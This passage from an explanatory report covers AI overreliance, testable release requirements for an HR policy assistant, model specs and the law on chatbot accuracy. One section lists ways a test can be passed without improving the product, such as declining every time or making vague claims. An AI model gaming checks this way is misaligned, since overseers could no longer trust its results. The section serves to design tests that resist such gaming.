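| New model | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| New model, no checking at all | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| A smaller improvement | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |
| A task on which the new model is no better | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

Undetected errors fall by more than half, even though users check far fewer answers. They would still fall by half if users stopped checking completely, because the new model makes only half as many errors in total as users previously missed. If each check takes 2 minutes, users also save 110 minutes per 100 answers.

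The new model's advantage is even larger when checks are imperfect. If a check catches 80% of errors, about 1.9% of the new model's answers are wrong and uncaught, compared with 5.2% of the old model's. Imperfect checks were catching fewer errors to begin with, so users lose less by giving them up.

Carelessness can still cancel the improvement. If the error rate fell only to 5%, for example, more errors would get through than before. The same two-point gap in outcomes could also disappear if people used the better model for more serious work, since total harm would return to its original level once the average error did about 2.1 times as much harm. More use can have the same effect on total harm, though it also brings more benefit.

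The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for a product team. A model may improve greatly on most tasks but not on, say, local voting rules. If users judge it by their overall experience and check less everywhere, their trust matches its accuracy on voting rules less well, and errors that get through there rise from 4% to 9.5%. Showing a warning or source on the tasks that haven't improved would help more than a general reminder to check.

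These checking rates are assumptions, and the real ones are hard to find. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares yearly counts of overreliance incidents with the release dates of major models. These counts can rise because more people use AI, so they can't show whether individual users have become more careless. A team could find out by recording how often its users open sources or run tests before and after a new model is released.

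### When a feature can wait

Whether to hold a release depends on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the user could catch it first. Leaving aside any legal duties, these might be reasonable decisions for six tasks:

| Task | Harm from an error | Can someone undo it? | Can the user catch it? | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a café | Small | Yes | Yes, on arrival | Nothing extra |
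| Drafting code | Moderate | Usually, before the code goes live | Yes, with good tests | A way to run tests |
| Summarising a contract | Large | Rarely, after signing | Only by finding the clause | The source passage beside each claim |
| Giving a voting deadline | A lost vote | Not after the deadline | Yes, on the official page | A link to that page, or no answer |
| Calculating a child's dose | Severe | Often not | A nurse can, but many parents can't | A visible calculation for nurses, a referral for parents |
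| Sending a payment | Large | Sometimes | Only before it goes | The user's approval of the amount and recipient |

A confidence percentage can wait in most of these cases. Calibrating it takes a lot of work, and users of the coding tool would learn more from running the tests. It becomes more urgent when users can check the output but not every time, as with a long contract, because a well-calibrated percentage helps them decide which passages to read.

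Product teams have to judge reversibility from the user's side. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't take back a message that someone had sent in anger on the model's advice. An error is also reversible only if someone notices it in time. A user will notice a wrong café address on arrival but may not notice a wrong registration deadline until the real one has passed.

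A team under pressure to ship can often release part of a product. A travel assistant could suggest restaurants from the first day and send users with visa questions to the government's website until its own answers have passed a test. The team learns from real use, and most users get most of the benefit. But the team has to make sure the assistant still sends users to the website when they reword their visa questions or say they're in a hurry.

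## How the requirements can be written, tested and enforced

A team can test whether a travel assistant is ready to take over visa questions only if someone has decided what counts as passing. The requirement that "users should trust it" doesn't define a pass or a fail, and neither does the advice to "reduce blind trust in AI-generated content" in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a set of design principles. To make either one testable and enforceable, a team has to add a measure, a threshold, a set of test cases and a consequence for failing.

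### One product worked through

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, expenses and other policies. It shows a passage from the staff handbook beside each claim and marks each answer either "high confidence" or "check with HR". The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Property | Requirement | Test | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | At least 95% of "high confidence" answers are right, and at least 70% of questions get a right answer with that mark | Enough real questions to produce 336 such answers on each topic | The team removes the mark from that topic |
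| Citation support | The passage beside a claim fully supports it at least 95% of the time | All claims in the same answers | The assistant shows handbook passages only |
| Consistency | For at least 90% of questions, the assistant answers all five wordings correctly (pass^5) | 200 questions in five wordings each | HR staff answer questions on the weak topics |
| Time to verify | The median employee takes at most 20 seconds to judge a claim, and at least 90% of judgements are right | 30 employees, with half of the claims false | Designers rework how sources appear |
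| Reliance | Employees accept at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 10% of right ones | 60 employees with 20 answers each, 5 of them wrong | The company releases only topics where employees can undo a mistake |

The 95% figure comes from a judgement about harm. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as sending an employee to HR unnecessarily, the assistant should answer confidently only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

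The test questions should come from what employees have actually asked HR, because people who write questions with the handbook open tend to reuse its wording. An HR specialist should write the correct answer to each question before seeing the assistant's. The test should include some questions that the handbook doesn't answer, where the only correct response is to say so. The team has to score each topic separately, since good results on expenses could hide bad ones on parental leave. When the company changes its leave policy, some of the answers on leave will no longer be correct, so the team has to run that topic's test again.

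### How many cases a 95% claim needs

As the earlier example of 20 right answers in a row showed, a short test proves little.

To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of answers are right, the team needs a test that an assistant at exactly 95% would pass no more than 5% of the time. If the team allows no errors, the number of answers $n$ has to satisfy:

$$0.95^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

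The team therefore needs 59 answers, all of them right. A longer test can allow up to $c$ errors, as long as:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{i}\,0.95^{\,n-i}\le 0.05$$

| Answers tested | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if really 97% right | If 98% right | If 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 37% | 70% | 96% |
| 336 | 10 | 57% | 92% | Over 99% |

All three tests protect users about equally well from an assistant that is right only 95% of the time. But a good assistant, one that is right 98% of the time, has a 70% chance of failing the shortest test. At 10 minutes per answer, the longest test takes an expert 56 hours per topic, so the company may want to make the 95% claim only for topics where mistakes are serious.

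These figures assume that errors are independent, but claims in the same answer often share a mistake. The formula used earlier for panels of model judges gives a rough correction. With five claims in each of 336 answers and a correlation of 0.25 between errors in the same answer, the 1,680 claims give about as much information as 840 independent ones.

The same correction applies when one person makes several decisions. In the reliance test, 60 employees each judge 5 wrong answers, for a total of 300 decisions. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 decisions provide about as much information as 167 independent ones. The company could then claim, with 95% confidence, that employees accept fewer than 20% of wrong answers only if they accepted no more than about 15% in the test.

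### Planting errors in a user test

The planted errors should be mistakes the assistant has made, shown with the passages it cited for them, because invented errors are often easier to spot. The company has to tell employees beforehand that some answers will be wrong and correct those answers before anyone acts on them.

That warning and an error rate of one in four both make employees more careful than usual, so the test will probably underestimate overreliance. A pilot lasting several weeks, with a few planted errors among ordinary answers, would be more realistic but slower and riskier.

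A 20% limit on the share of wrong answers employees accept is also ambitious. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who saw sources without explanations still accepted 68% of wrong answers. Those questions were hard, though, and a handbook passage beside the claim should be easier to check than a web page. If employees still accept half of the wrong answers, the company can't rely on them to catch errors and should require higher accuracy from the assistant or keep risky topics with HR.

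### How a team can pass without improving the product

Each requirement is easy to get around. A team could meet the first half of the calibration requirement by reserving "high confidence" for trivial answers, such as the office address. The second half prevents this by requiring correct answers marked "high confidence" for 70% of questions.

The assistant can score higher on citation support by making fewer and vaguer claims. The answer "Your leave depends on your contract" may be fully supported by the handbook but useless to the employee. The HR specialist should therefore list the facts each answer needs and count any missing fact as a failure.

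An assistant can be perfectly consistent by declining every time or by repeating stored answers. Declining should therefore count as a failure when the handbook has the answer, and the five wordings should be new to the assistant.

Employees will verify claims quickly if the design encourages them to glance at a quotation and click "confirm", so the time limit comes with a minimum for correct judgements, and half of the claims are false. Overreliance falls if the planted errors are absurd, such as 300 days of annual leave, so the test uses real errors. It also falls if a stern warning makes employees reject everything, so the test limits how often they can reject right answers.

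A team can also retake the test until it passes. If it tests ten versions of an assistant, each right exactly 95% of the time, on 336 new answers per version, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. If the team reuses the same questions, it may also start to tune the assistant to them. Someone outside the team should keep the questions, replace them regularly and record every attempt.

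### What happens after a failure

*Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, gives this rule: "Only launch if you can meet the bar that you've set". OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception before the GPT-4o release but used them mainly to track progress. A company can enforce its requirements by naming one person who may stop a release, preferably someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. If that person allows an exception, the record should state the reason and when the exception ends.

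The assistant also needs checks after release. Suppose an HR specialist reviews 50 random "high confidence" answers a week and withdraws the mark if seven or more are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the rate jumped to 15%, the check would have a 64% chance of catching it in the first week. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, so the weekly sample can't replace the full test when the model changes.

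### What model developers say their models should do

The company's assistant probably runs on a model from another company, which has made its own decisions about honesty. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI required its models to express doubt whenever the doubt would or should affect what the user does. They had to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them.

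A tester can sort answers into these five groups, but the ranking doesn't determine when a model should answer. Suppose a hedged answer has a 60% chance of being right, a hedged right answer scores 0.5 and declining scores 0. If a hedged wrong answer scores −0.5, answering scores 0.1 on average. If it scores −1, answering scores −0.1 on average and the model should decline. Both scores fit OpenAI's ranking, so the company has to choose the numbers.

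Developers can also override these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to hide that a bot named Fred runs on GPT-4, and Fred may tell a user who asks that it isn't sure. Overriding the rule against lying takes an explicit instruction. But the advice on uncertainty is only a guideline, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone can change how a model applies a guideline. An instruction to sound friendly and decisive might therefore remove useful hedges, which is another reason to test with the product's own instructions.

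OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one reorganised around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same, but users can now override the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which they previously couldn't.

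Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". These properties differ because a model can report its confidence sincerely and still be wrongly sure of an answer. A team can test calibration by comparing Claude's stated confidence with its accuracy, but testing the second property also requires an estimate of the model's internal confidence.

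Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI was in 2025 about what a business can make the model say. A business may have Claude use another name or decline to discuss a topic, but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude may avoid confirming which model a product uses, but should never directly deny being Claude. These limits are easy to test by giving the model a forbidden instruction and counting how often it follows it.

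Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI calls its spec a target and usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of its models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the spec. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 parts of it and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied with the spec on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

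Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view, and it has fewer than three prompts for each part of the spec. Even if a model complied on all three prompts about one rule, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it follows the rule more than 37% of the time. The prompts also cover simple everyday situations, and the grader is an OpenAI model that may miss the same kinds of errors as the models it grades.

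In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argues that developers should publish results for each behaviour in their model specs, including how well models express uncertainty. Chan warns that this could make the specs worse, because developers might leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve or describe them vaguely. Chan also thinks companies building on a model may be better placed to specify how it should behave in their field. OpenAI, for example, can't know how an employer wants its assistant to handle an ambiguous rule about parental leave.

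### Design guidance from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* covers products that draw on a reliable source, as the policy assistant does. Teams using it first assess what mistakes the AI makes, how much harm they could do and which users are most at risk. Teams then work towards three goals: users should understand what the system can do, know when to verify an answer, and find it easy to do so.

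The third goal is the most testable. Microsoft recommends measuring users' accuracy, time and satisfaction when they verify answers, which matches two of the requirements above if the test includes wrong answers. A team can test the first goal by asking employees questions about the product, such as whether a summary can leave things out. But Microsoft gives no thresholds, so a team could follow every step and still have no basis for blocking a release.

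Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) had warned in a review of about 50 papers. The experiments on explanations and highlighting described earlier give this some support. The warning is a good reason to test the whole product with users, even if each feature has worked elsewhere.

Google PAIR recommends showing confidence only when it affects the user's decision, and asks what anyone would do differently at 85.8% and 87%. A product that uses categories such as high and low should state what to do in each case. The label "check with HR" meets this requirement, as anyone can confirm by reading it. Google PAIR's sample questions for user research are less useful because they measure trust in a recommendation or satisfaction with an explanation. Employees could report high levels of both and still accept wrong answers.

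### Duties to explain and duties to be accurate

The law can require a company to explain a decision, to be accurate, or both. A bank might explain exactly how it reached a wrong credit decision, or make a right one that nobody can explain. In the EU, the two kinds of duty come from different rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers give the businesses using a high-risk system enough information to interpret its output, including its accuracy | Information |
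| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Oversight |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers declare that level | Accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A business that uses certain high-risk systems explains their role in a decision to a person it significantly affects | Explanation |
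| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | A company gives people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Explanation |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that helps decide who gets promoted is probably high-risk, while one that only explains the leave policy probably is not. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, but a provider still has to choose, justify and measure a level, so it needs something like the requirements above.

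The GDPR already requires companies to explain some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

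The right to an explanation is close to a legal requirement for faithfulness. A language model's plausible justification might not meet it, because the justification may leave out what influenced the decision. A company could get better evidence by changing one fact at a time and recording whether the decision changes. The right doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but it can help a person find an error and challenge it.

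Chan describes two further duties that concern the models themselves. Under a US executive order, models that the federal government buys must answer factual questions truthfully. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to submit their model specs to the EU's AI Office, which lets the regulator see what the developer intended.

Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of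 the website was more reliable than another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that linking to the correct policy won't necessarily protect a company if its chatbot misstates that policy.

In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host faced accusations of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the statement. The host had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. In September 2025, however, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

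*Moffatt* is the closest comparison for the policy assistant, although employment law could lead to a different result. The company writes the policy and supplies the assistant, and its employees have good reason to believe the assistant's answers about their own leave. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may therefore protect the company less than it protected OpenAI.
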